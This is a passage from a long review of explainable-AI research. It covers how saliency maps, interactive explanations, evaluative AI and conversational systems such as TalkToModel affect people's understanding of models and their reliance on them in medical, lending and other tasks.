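Seeing the model's prediction helped, but none of the maps made a significant difference to people's accuracy or to how closely they followed the model. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as showing people a sound map. People rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, giving the sound maps an average of 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71.

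Some participants had noticed the problem. One wrote that the model had done badly at recognising facial features but that its ages sounded mostly right, "so i sort of went with it". This was sensible, because the predictions were fairly good and the participant could compare them with the face. People can therefore ignore a map without having misunderstood it, and an experimenter who measures only the final guess cannot tell whether a participant ignored the map or misunderstood it.

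*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then measured how their accuracy changed when they saw a model's predictions, with or without heat maps.

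| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the maps recovered only about two points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it does show that the maps left most of the harm in place. Regulators had hoped for more, since recent guidance had called for explanations to limit the damage from model errors.

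The heat maps could have warned clinicians that the model was biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a version that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. They knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, which was enough to reject the prediction, just as Ribeiro's students knew enough to reject a classifier that relied on snow.

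The students were looking for faults in the classifier because they had to decide whether to trust it, but the clinicians had to work out what was wrong with a patient. Someone doing that may read a highlighted bone as a place to look for disease. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand the explanation itself as well as what it communicates. The clinicians could have learned from a colleague that the model was relying on the patient's bones, though they could also have learned it from a printed sentence.

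### Where the clinical evidence stands in 2026

Research on doctors has grown quickly since that trial. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, 23 of them from 2025. Attribution methods appeared in 37. Most studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias.

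They report that 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured clinical decisions found a positive effect. This count makes explanations look more useful than they were. In one study they cite as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. Nearly all of the improvement came with the prediction, and the further gain with the map was not significant.

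Only one of the low-risk studies tested explanations during real-time clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency doctors saw an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. This is weak evidence against maps in particular, because the predictions had no effect either. In another study, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but did not change how much the clinicians trusted the system.

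Very few studies have tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting bad advice. Of the six that measured this directly, two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately incorrect recommendations. Both designs that helped were built to counter over-reliance. One gave clinicians contrasting explanations, and the other made the advice harder to accept without thinking.

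A study can miss over-reliance if the model never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a favourable result, but it included only cases in which its mock-up algorithm gave correct advice. Anything that persuaded participants to follow the algorithm would have made them more accurate, whether or not they understood it. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair performance.

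Recent work on written explanations suggests that a fixed display can help or harm depending on what it contains. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases with no AI advice or with a language model's standard answer, list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary, physicians did best with the step-by-step reasoning and were better at judging when to rely on it. The list of diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

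Each group had only 23 to 30 physicians. None of them could reply to the text, so conversation cannot explain the differences between the groups. Unlike a heat map, written reasoning has steps that a doctor can check one at a time.

### Data scientists who misread their tools

Even people who build models can misread attributions. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two explanation tools, one of them the standard SHAP software, and then surveyed 197 others. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

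The researchers had planted common faults in a dataset about people's incomes to see whether the tools would help participants find them. For example, they replaced some high earners' ages with 38, the average age in the data. The charts then showed a spike at 38, as though people of exactly that age were especially likely to earn a lot. The spike was a reason to check the data, but some participants accepted it as a fact about income. The charts accurately reflected the model, but the spike came from the fault in its training data.

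The loan developer in the first section faced a similar problem, because a long debt bar might mean either a heavily indebted applicant or a column in the wrong units. To tell these apart, a developer has to suspect an error, and a tidy chart may make that less likely. Doctors can also misjudge how well they understand a display. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose ratings of their own understanding often differed from their actual comprehension of six kinds of explanation.

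The data scientists might have discovered their mistake if a colleague had asked them what the spike meant, or if they had been given a printed instruction to check how many people in the data were exactly 38.

### Four possible reasons for the poor results

The exchange view accounts for much of this pattern. In most of these experiments, viewers saw a map whether or not anything had puzzled them, and they could not ask what it meant. People learned most when the task had already given them a question they could answer from the map. But weak results would also be likely if the maps were unfaithful, the tasks were too hard, or people tend to defer to machines.

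Some attributions are too unfaithful to a model to teach people anything about it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had shown this for certain heat maps, and *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives an example with text. The researchers altered film reviews so that only the choice between "a" and "the" indicated whether a review was positive. Their model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so it must have relied on those words. Yet its attention scores, which people sometimes read as attributions, gave those words only 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

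People struggle even with maps that are faithful by design. Kim and colleagues tested BagNet, a model that makes a heat map for each possible class, adds up the values in each map and chooses the class with the highest total. To find out which of four bird species BagNet had chosen, participants only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The four maps evidently looked too similar for people to add up by eye. Making the maps more faithful would not have solved this. Colin and colleagues also found that a standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which maps helped people.

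Other failures occurred because the images were hard to judge. People who cannot tell two dog breeds apart will have trouble judging a label whatever display they see, and the two foxes differ in ways that a saliency map cannot show. But clinicians can tell bones from lungs, so difficulty reading the image does not explain their results with the biased X-ray model well.

Deference is a better explanation there. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased predictions without a map, which shows how strongly a wrong answer alone can influence experienced people. Alqaraawi's participants also expected the network to succeed far more often than it did. Having people make their own judgement first might help. Chu and colleagues tried this by asking for a guess before and after showing the model's prediction, but the average error was 8.5 years, about the same as when people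 saw the prediction straight away.

If the main problem is that people defer to the model, conversation might make it worse, because a fluent answer to a follow-up question could make a wrong prediction more convincing. The remedy would then be to make people check the model, whether or not they can ask follow-up questions.

The experiments described here compared a fixed map with no map or with another fixed display, so none of them can separate these explanations from the need for an exchange.

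An experiment that could do so would adapt Schober and Clark's comparison between people who can respond and people who can only listen. It could use a model with a planted shortcut, like the one that diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age, so that the researchers would know the right explanation and could check that the maps were faithful. All participants would study the same cases for the same length of time, including some that the model had got wrong. There would be four groups:

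| Group | What they get |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The model's predictions |
| Map | The predictions and fixed heat maps |
| Conversation | The predictions, the maps and someone who knows the model and answers their questions |
| Recording | The predictions, the maps and a recording of one conversation from the group above |

Afterwards, everyone would predict the model's output for new cases and decide which of its diagnoses to accept, without maps or help. The difference between the map and prediction groups would show what the maps contribute. If the recording group did better than the map group, the extra information in the questions and answers would be responsible, and a hospital could print that information under the map.

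Only a better result for the conversation group than for the recording group would show that people learn more when they can respond. Schober and Clark's results suggest that the conversation group would do better, but the difference might disappear if most clinicians had the same question about the highlighted bones.

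## Letting the user explore: contrasts, edits and corrections, 2015 to 2026

A developer can add controls to a heat map or bar chart so that viewers can change something and see what happens. Chromik and Butz's *Human-XAI Interaction* reviews 91 publications on explanation interfaces. Some interfaces let people inspect a model, for example by changing its inputs, and others let them change the model itself. Both kinds let viewers test their own ideas, even if nobody is there to answer questions in words.

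### From one chart to an inquiry

The bank's two-fact model gave the refused applicant a score of 60, and the limit for approval is 30. Her chart shows 25 for the late payment and 35 for high debt. Suppose the bank puts this chart on a web page with controls. She first compares herself with her sister, who has the same debt but was approved. The late payment now has a bar of 40 and the debt has none. She then removes the late payment from a copy of her application, and the model scores the copy at 20 and approves it. When she puts the late payment back and lowers the debt instead, the score is 10 and the copy is also approved. The two edits show her that either change alone would have been enough, which neither chart showed.

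An edit also avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, because the new score is the model's actual output for the edited application. But the result holds only for that application. If she raises her income without changing her debt-to-income ratio, she will get a score for someone who could not exist. She also cannot remove a late payment from her past. A real model may use so many facts that nobody could try every combination.

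The loan officer suspects the model rejected the nurse's application because the nurse had recently moved. She can compare the charts of applicants the model got wrong with the charts of those it got right, and see whether time at the current address has a long bar only when the model was wrong. She can then change that fact on the nurse's application and see whether the model approves it. If the software allows corrections, she can reduce the weight of time at the current address and see how this affects other applicants.

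### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested EluciDebug, a program that let people make such corrections. It looked like an email program and sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It explained each prediction, and users could correct the model by editing the list of words it relied on. Kulesza and colleagues call this exchange explanatory debugging.

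For each message, users saw the words that had influenced the prediction, coloured by topic and sized by how strongly they indicated it. A bar graph showed the size of each folder, which also affected the prediction. Another panel listed every word the classifier used, with bars for its importance to each topic. Users could add or remove words, drag the bars up and down, and label messages as hockey or baseball. Arrows showed how each change had affected the program's confidence in its predictions, and an undo button reversed changes to the words.

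Dragging a bar changed the model directly. The classifier estimated how typical a word was of a topic as

P(word | topic) = (F + p) / (ΣF + Σp)

F is the number of times the word appears in messages already labelled with that topic, p is an extra count that is normally 1, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which together appear 90 times in the hockey messages, and "ice" appears four times. The estimate for "ice" is (4 + 1) / (90 + 10) = 0.05. If a user drags the bar up and the program raises p for "ice" to 26, the estimate becomes 30 / 125 = 0.24. The correction has the same effect on the estimate as 25 more occurrences of "ice" in the hockey messages.

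Kulesza and colleagues gave 40 people this program and 37 others a version without the explanations or word controls, in which they could only label messages. No participant had more than introductory programming experience. Each classifier started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Afterwards, they read 12 short messages on other topics and explained how the classifier would sort them.

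| Average result | Full program | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy of the classifier people worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy when it used every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

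People who used the full program scored 52% higher on understanding. Most of the gain came from words with no obvious connection to a topic, on which they scored 6.8 out of 8, compared with 2.8 for the others. But only they could see a list of important words during the test, so some of the gain may come from reading the list rather than from a better mental model. Neither group understood the effect of folder size well.

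The full program also produced the more accurate classifier during the session. When the researchers later recalculated accuracy using every word in the labelled messages, the classifiers from people who had only labelled were more accurate, because those people had labelled almost four times as many messages. Each action in the full program still improved the classifier more, so corrections are most useful when examples are scarce.

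The comparison group could neither see explanations nor edit them, so the experiment cannot show how much each of these helped. Participants could also judge the messages reliably, since almost anyone can tell a message about hockey from one about baseball. A loan officer, however, does not know who will repay, and her corrections would affect strangers, so a bank would have to check them against past loans.

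*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes a system that lets healthcare experts remove variables from a diabetes model's training data, or limit the range of those variables, and then see how the retrained model's accuracy changes. Three studies involved 174 experts, and those with more experience in their field were more confident and effective when they adjusted the data by hand.

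### The Explanation Scorecard

In the 2023 paper that criticised "spoon feeding", Hoffman and colleagues also published the Explanation Scorecard, a scale for judging how much an explanation helps users make sense of a system. It has seven levels, plus a null level for systems that give users no basis for understanding them. A lone heat map is at Level 1. They used the scale to score 34 systems described in 33 articles, chosen from 165 because they contained real machine-generated explanations.

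| Level | What the user gets | Example at the bank | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the model responded to | The bar chart | 9 |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Approved applicants who repaid | 3 |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Approved applicants who defaulted | 2 |
| 4. AI reasoning | The rules by which it decides | "We refuse anyone who scores above 30" | 6 |
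| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | "The credit agency had the nurse's old address" | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | How the output would change | The applicant removes the late payment and sees an approval | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to improve the model or its explanations while learning about it | The officer corrects how the model treats people who have moved, and the charts change | 2 |

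A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it lacks the levels below. The last column counts the scores that Hoffman and colleagues list for individual systems. Those scores put 14 systems at Level 6 or 7, but their conclusion gives 11 reports.

The levels were hard to apply. The first two raters agreed on only about half the systems, partly because they were unsure what counted as a success or a failure. Discussion raised their agreement to 70%. After a third rater joined and the team revised the definitions, each pair agreed on 70% to 87% of the systems, and the raters resolved their remaining disagreements in a final discussion. All three raters helped write the paper and revised the scale while scoring these same systems, so new raters might agree less often.

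Some of the final scores also look inconsistent. Hoffman and colleagues describe two image systems in nearly the same terms, yet one scored 6 and the other 7. Both show saliency maps and sets of images, and let users mark the images the system got wrong.

A system can reach Level 6 without giving the user any controls. One such system prints sentences telling people they would have received a loan if their income had been $45,000 instead of $30,000. A letter containing that sentence would be a one-shot explanation. Hoffman and colleagues also say that comparing several saliency maps can raise an explanation from Level 1 to Level 6. By that standard, Kim and colleagues' four bird maps might reach Level 6, though they barely helped people correct the model's mistakes.

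The Scorecard therefore ranks the support an explanation offers, which may differ from what people learn from it. Hoffman and colleagues leave to future research whether higher levels lead to better mental models. They also found that only 11 of the original 165 reports discussed experiments with human participants.

### Interactive displays against static ones

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared interactive and static displays. In an online experiment, 199 people tried to understand an algorithm that sorted applicants to a graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some could change an applicant's test scores and other attributes and watch the decision change. Others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Two of the four interfaces also had a bar chart that showed how the weighted attributes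 added up to the decision.

People who could change the attributes understood the algorithm better, both by their own account and in a quiz that included predicting its decisions. The bar chart improved quiz results but not how well people felt they understood the algorithm. The interactive displays took longer to use, so some of the gain may have come from extra study time. Neither the type of display nor people's understanding of the algorithm affected their trust in it.

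The algorithm was also unusually easy to explore because it was linear. Each attribute always moved the underlying score by the same amount per unit, so people could learn about one attribute at a time. In the bank's model, by contrast, removing the late payment lowers the score by 40 if debt is high and by only 10 if it is not. A user has to try the same edit on different applicants to discover this.

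Understanding an algorithm may not help people make better decisions with it. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan tested interactive explanations on three prediction tasks, using some cases that resembled the model's training data and others that did not. People considered the AI's help more useful when they could interact with the explanations, but their performance improved little. Liu and colleagues warn that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases.

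The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues asked people to predict the algorithm's output, and experimenting with an algorithm is a good way to learn what it does. To make better decisions, people also have to recognise when the algorithm is wrong, and they may not know enough about the subject to do that.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision aids should often stop recommending answers. Miller compares two friends who give advice: Bluster, who always tells you what to do and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster, and calls the alternative evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support.

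At the bank, the officer might tell the software that she is inclined to approve the nurse's loan. The software would list the facts that suggest the nurse will repay and the facts that suggest otherwise, and do the same for a smaller loan if the officer asked. It would not have to give its own verdict. A conventional system that explains why it chose refusal over approval gives only reasons for refusing.

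What needs explaining also changes. A saliency map is supposed to explain the model's output, but the officer mainly wants to know whether the nurse will repay. Miller's proposal therefore draws on research into how people make decisions, including Peirce's account of abduction and Klein's studies of experts. Miller also cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. The trainees who did best quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better.

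Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran what they believe was the first controlled test of the proposal. They measured how strongly each fact x supports a hypothesis h with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 10% of borrowers who repay have had a recent late payment, compared with 30% of those who do not repay. The weight of a late payment is log(0.1 / 0.3), or about −1.1, for "will repay" and +1.1 for "will not repay", so it counts against repayment. With only two hypotheses, evidence for one is always evidence against the other, so seeing both weights adds nothing. The display is more informative with three or more hypotheses.

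In the experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it, and another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction | Evidence about all three prices |
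|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is better when people are confident in their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better on it than either other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in time taken. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more often, and some noticed when two prices had similar support.

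The result depends on how often the model is wrong. The evidence display reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points but increased disagreement with correct ones by about 7. If these rates stayed the same, people would make fewer mistakes seeing the recommendation when the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. A bank with a model more accurate than that might therefore get worse decisions by hiding the prediction.

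People who saw all the evidence still made mistakes when it was misleading. For one expensive house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant in that condition of the second experiment chose medium.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants received no AI help, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or only those tools. The simulated advice, written in advance by GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with only the exploration tools took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with only a recommendation.

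Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present. In the theory they used, two people can be equally good at telling cases apart but make different mistakes. For example, one loan officer catches 50% of bad borrowers and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, while another catches 60% and wrongly refuses 15%. They are about equally good at distinguishing the borrowers, but the second needs less evidence to refuse someone. The threshold is

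c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the proportion of real cases a person detects, F is the proportion of false alarms, and Z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first officer's threshold is 0.64 and the second's is 0.39.

Compared with no AI help, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people had exploration tools as well as a recommendation, the threshold still fell by 0.21, so the tools did not undo the recommendation's influence. The tools alone produced no significant change.

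The baseline threshold was 1.16, where zero is neutral, so people were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Recommendations lowered the threshold, making people less reluctant. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on how serious false alarms are compared with missed cases. Their concern is easier to justify in their example of a forensic analyst, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person.

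Other researchers are extending the proposal. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that uses concepts found in the image to give evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. This could supply some of the information that heat maps leave out. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues suggest having several models put forward competing hypotheses and evidence and deliberate over them. Theirs is a position paper, so whether this would help people decide is still unknown.

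### Busy users and favourite theories

Exploring takes time that many users do not have. If the loan officer spent an extra 20 seconds on each of forty applications, roughly the difference Benk and Miller found, her work would take about 13 minutes longer. Miller accepts that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore recommendations, but replies that they may engage more when they control which options they examine. For now, Miller recommends the approach for infrequent, high-stakes decisions made by someone who is accountable and has time to think.

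*Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) similarly advises designers to ask for this effort only where it has high value. The officer might use the full set of controls when a refusal surprises her and a simple chart the rest of the time. But this would not help with bad decisions that don't surprise her.

Good design can also reduce the effort. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open the source documents beside each verdict. About two-thirds of the participants opened every document. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the documents. They may have opened the documents because they already doubted the advice, so this result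 does not prove that the documents made them more critical.

Exploration can also strengthen a mistaken belief. Suppose the applicant is sure she was refused only because of her debt. She lowers the debt on the web page, the model approves her, and she concludes that she was right. She never tries removing the late payment, which would also have led to an approval. Likewise, the officer who thinks the model is too harsh on the self-employed might look only at refused self-employed people and never check whether the model also refuses similar employees.

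Miller's answer is to show evidence both for and against the user's idea, as Rudolph's best trainees did for themselves. The bank's software could also try each single change and list all those that would reverse the decision. The applicant would have less control over what she examined, but she would learn about changes she might never have thought to test.

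## Explaining a model through dialogue, 2019 to 2026

People can test an idea with sliders and filters only if they know which ones to use. A loan officer may wonder whether the model penalises people who have just moved house too heavily, without realising that she could filter past applicants by time at their address. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same problem with dashboards for clinicians, who have to work out which view answers a medical question and often end up just browsing. If the officer could type her question in ordinary language, software could choose the operation for her.

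### What practitioners wanted

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research with diagnostic models, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

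All 26 interviewees valued getting some understanding of a deep learning model, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for and against a prediction. But 24 disliked that they couldn't ask follow-up questions about an explanation. Twenty-four also brought up the idea of dialogue before the interviewers did, and one of the other two wanted it when asked. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis.

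Twenty-four also complained that they couldn't tell how accurate an explanation was and wanted a dialogue system to tell them. Seventeen wanted the system to choose which explanation method to run. These requests are more specific than a wish for conversation, and a designer could meet the first by printing an accuracy estimate under a chart.

Hoffman's interviewees were much less enthusiastic about explanations. Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited people who already used explanation tools and had run into the tools' limits. These interviews are good evidence of what frustrates such users, but they can't show that conversation would help them understand a model better.

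### From a typed question to a computed answer

Several of the same researchers then built a system that answers typed questions about a model. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it works with any model that classifies the rows of a table, such as patients or loan applicants. It handles each question in three steps:

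1. A language model translates the question into a short command. If a doctor asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10, the command selects those patients, adds 10 to their BMI and requests new predictions.
2. The system runs the command on the data and the model.
3. It fills in a ready-made sentence with the results. In this example, the share of patients whom the model predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

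If the doctor next asks how important BMI is for "these people", the command includes an operation that looks up the last group she selected. She can then ask which features matter more than BMI for the same group, or which kinds of patient the model gets wrong.

The researchers wrote questions with blanks, and the system filled the blanks with the column names of a new dataset to produce 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. While the language model writes a command, the software blocks any word that would make it invalid, though a valid command can still be the wrong one. On questions that people had reworded, the best version produced exactly the right command 64% of the time for a loan dataset, 66% for one about reoffending and 77% for one about diabetes. It did much worse when the right command had a structure that was missing from its training examples.

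A mistranslation can give the user an accurate answer to a question she didn't ask. TalkToModel's ready-made sentences offer some protection because they state which group and which change the answer covers. A doctor who meant patients over 40 can see that the answer is about patients over 30.

When a question calls for a feature attribution, TalkToModel computes several, using SHAP and four settings of LIME, and chooses the one whose top-ranked features affect the output most. For a chosen set of features, it measures this effect as

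Fudge = (1/N) × Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case, and m is a list with a 1 for each feature in the set and a 0 for each other feature. Each εₙ is a list of small random changes, and ⊙ multiplies it by m entry by entry, so that only the features in the set change. The sum runs over N = 10,000 such lists of changes. The system calculates this for the top feature, then for the top two, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds the results.

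Suppose LIME ranks an applicant's debt first and SHAP ranks her income first. One way to test the rankings is to change each feature slightly and measure how far the score moves. If changes to debt move it by 6 points on average and changes to income move it by 2, LIME's top feature is the better choice by this test. The test ignores the sizes of the attributions and rewards sensitivity to small changes. An applicant who asks why the bank treated her differently from her sister needs a comparison between the two of them, which the attribution that does best on this test may not provide.

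Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people who had studied it at graduate level. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes model with one system and five similar questions with the other.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that health workers answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
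| Correct answers among those | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Questions that people trained in machine learning answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct answers among those | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Among the health workers, 78% felt more confident in the answers they reached through conversation, and 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the people trained in machine learning. One of the people trained in machine learning said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

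A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. TalkToModel could answer this directly, while dashboard users had to open the right tab, select the patient and compare the features. Two questions of this kind accounted for almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard. The study shows that conversation can make facts about a model much easier to find. Slack and colleagues did not test whether people could afterwards predict the model's output without help, or measure how much they trusted the model.

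Newer systems rely more on language models. The assistant in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) helps people read charts of how each feature contributes to a forecast of bicycle demand. When someone asks about a prediction, it can call functions that query the forecasting model.

### Choosing the next move

TalkToModel responds only when the user asks a question and does not estimate what the user has understood. An adaptive explainer uses such an estimate to decide what to do next, which turns the theory of monitoring and scaffolding into a procedure. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* lists several proposals for adaptive explainers, including one by Robrecht and Kopp (2023).

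A very simple adaptive explainer could divide a loan refusal into facts and store, for each fact, the probability that the applicant understands it. Suppose the probability that she knows her car loan counts as debt is 0.5. The program explains the point and she types "ok". If people who understand reply this way 80% of the time, and people who don't understand do so 40% of the time, the new probability is

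(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

The program could instead ask her to pick out her debts from a list. If 90% of people who understand would get this right, compared with 20% of those who don't, a correct answer raises the probability to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

If the program needs a probability of 0.8 before it moves on, it responds to "ok" with a further question or an example, and to the correct answer with the next fact. A wrong answer lowers the probability, and the program tries a different explanation. These responses depend on how much weight the designer gives each signal. The answers Chi's pupils gave to "do you understand?" did not correlate with how much they learned, so a program that took "ok" as strong evidence would often move on too soon.

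Evidence that such programs work is still limited. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 study by Robrecht and colleagues as showing that more adaptive dialogues explain better. In their own study, they tested whether a general language model could monitor and scaffold when instructed to, without an explicit store of probabilities.

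One study analysed conversations in which 277 people spent up to 15 minutes learning about the board game Quarto, the sleep cycle or black holes from Llama 3.1, an open model released in 2024. For some participants, the model's instructions were only to explain the topic. For others, the instructions also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both.

| Average result | Basic instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
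|---|---|---|
| Messages that participants sent | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Participants' rating of co-construction (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions about applying the knowledge answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the other two were not. The fuller instructions made people more active and made the conversation seem more like a joint effort, but on average people did not understand the topic better. With the fuller instructions, more people did very well on comprehension and more did badly.

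The model was better at asking questions than at using the answers. Fichtel and colleagues found 14 conversations in which someone signalled that they had not understood, and compared the model's wording before and after the signal. Reading difficulty, by a standard measure, fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, but rose by 38% for Quarto. Harder text seldom helps a confused beginner, though 14 conversations is a small sample and easier wording is only one kind of scaffolding.

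Participants who did more of the explaining understood slightly more. This fits the research on self-explanation, although people who already understand a topic also find it easier to explain. The experiment had no group that only read a page about the topic, so it can't show what the conversations added. Much stronger language models have appeared since. The topics were also public knowledge, which a language model can learn in training. Training would not teach it why a bank's model refused one applicant.

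### Effects on understanding and on trust

The most encouraging comparison used human experts in place of software. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 people chose the best of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave the same labels to five photographs, so only their LIME or Grad-CAM maps could help people choose. Half the participants then discussed another map in a text chat with a machine learning expert, whom they believed to be an automatic system. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a chat, studying the same material alone. Everyone then chose again.

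| Map and activity | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Trust before (out of 7) | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.15 | 4.92 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.40 | 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.22 | 4.42 |

Conversation improved people's choices by 15 percentage points for LIME and 10 for Grad-CAM, and their trust in the explanation method rose by almost 0.8 points afterwards. Reading made little difference to either.

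Both groups had the same amount of time, but participants who could talk to an expert got answers that the readers never saw. The participants with an expert asked 397 questions, mostly about basic ideas in machine learning, what explanation methods are and how they work. No group read someone else's conversation, so part of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from taking part in a conversation.

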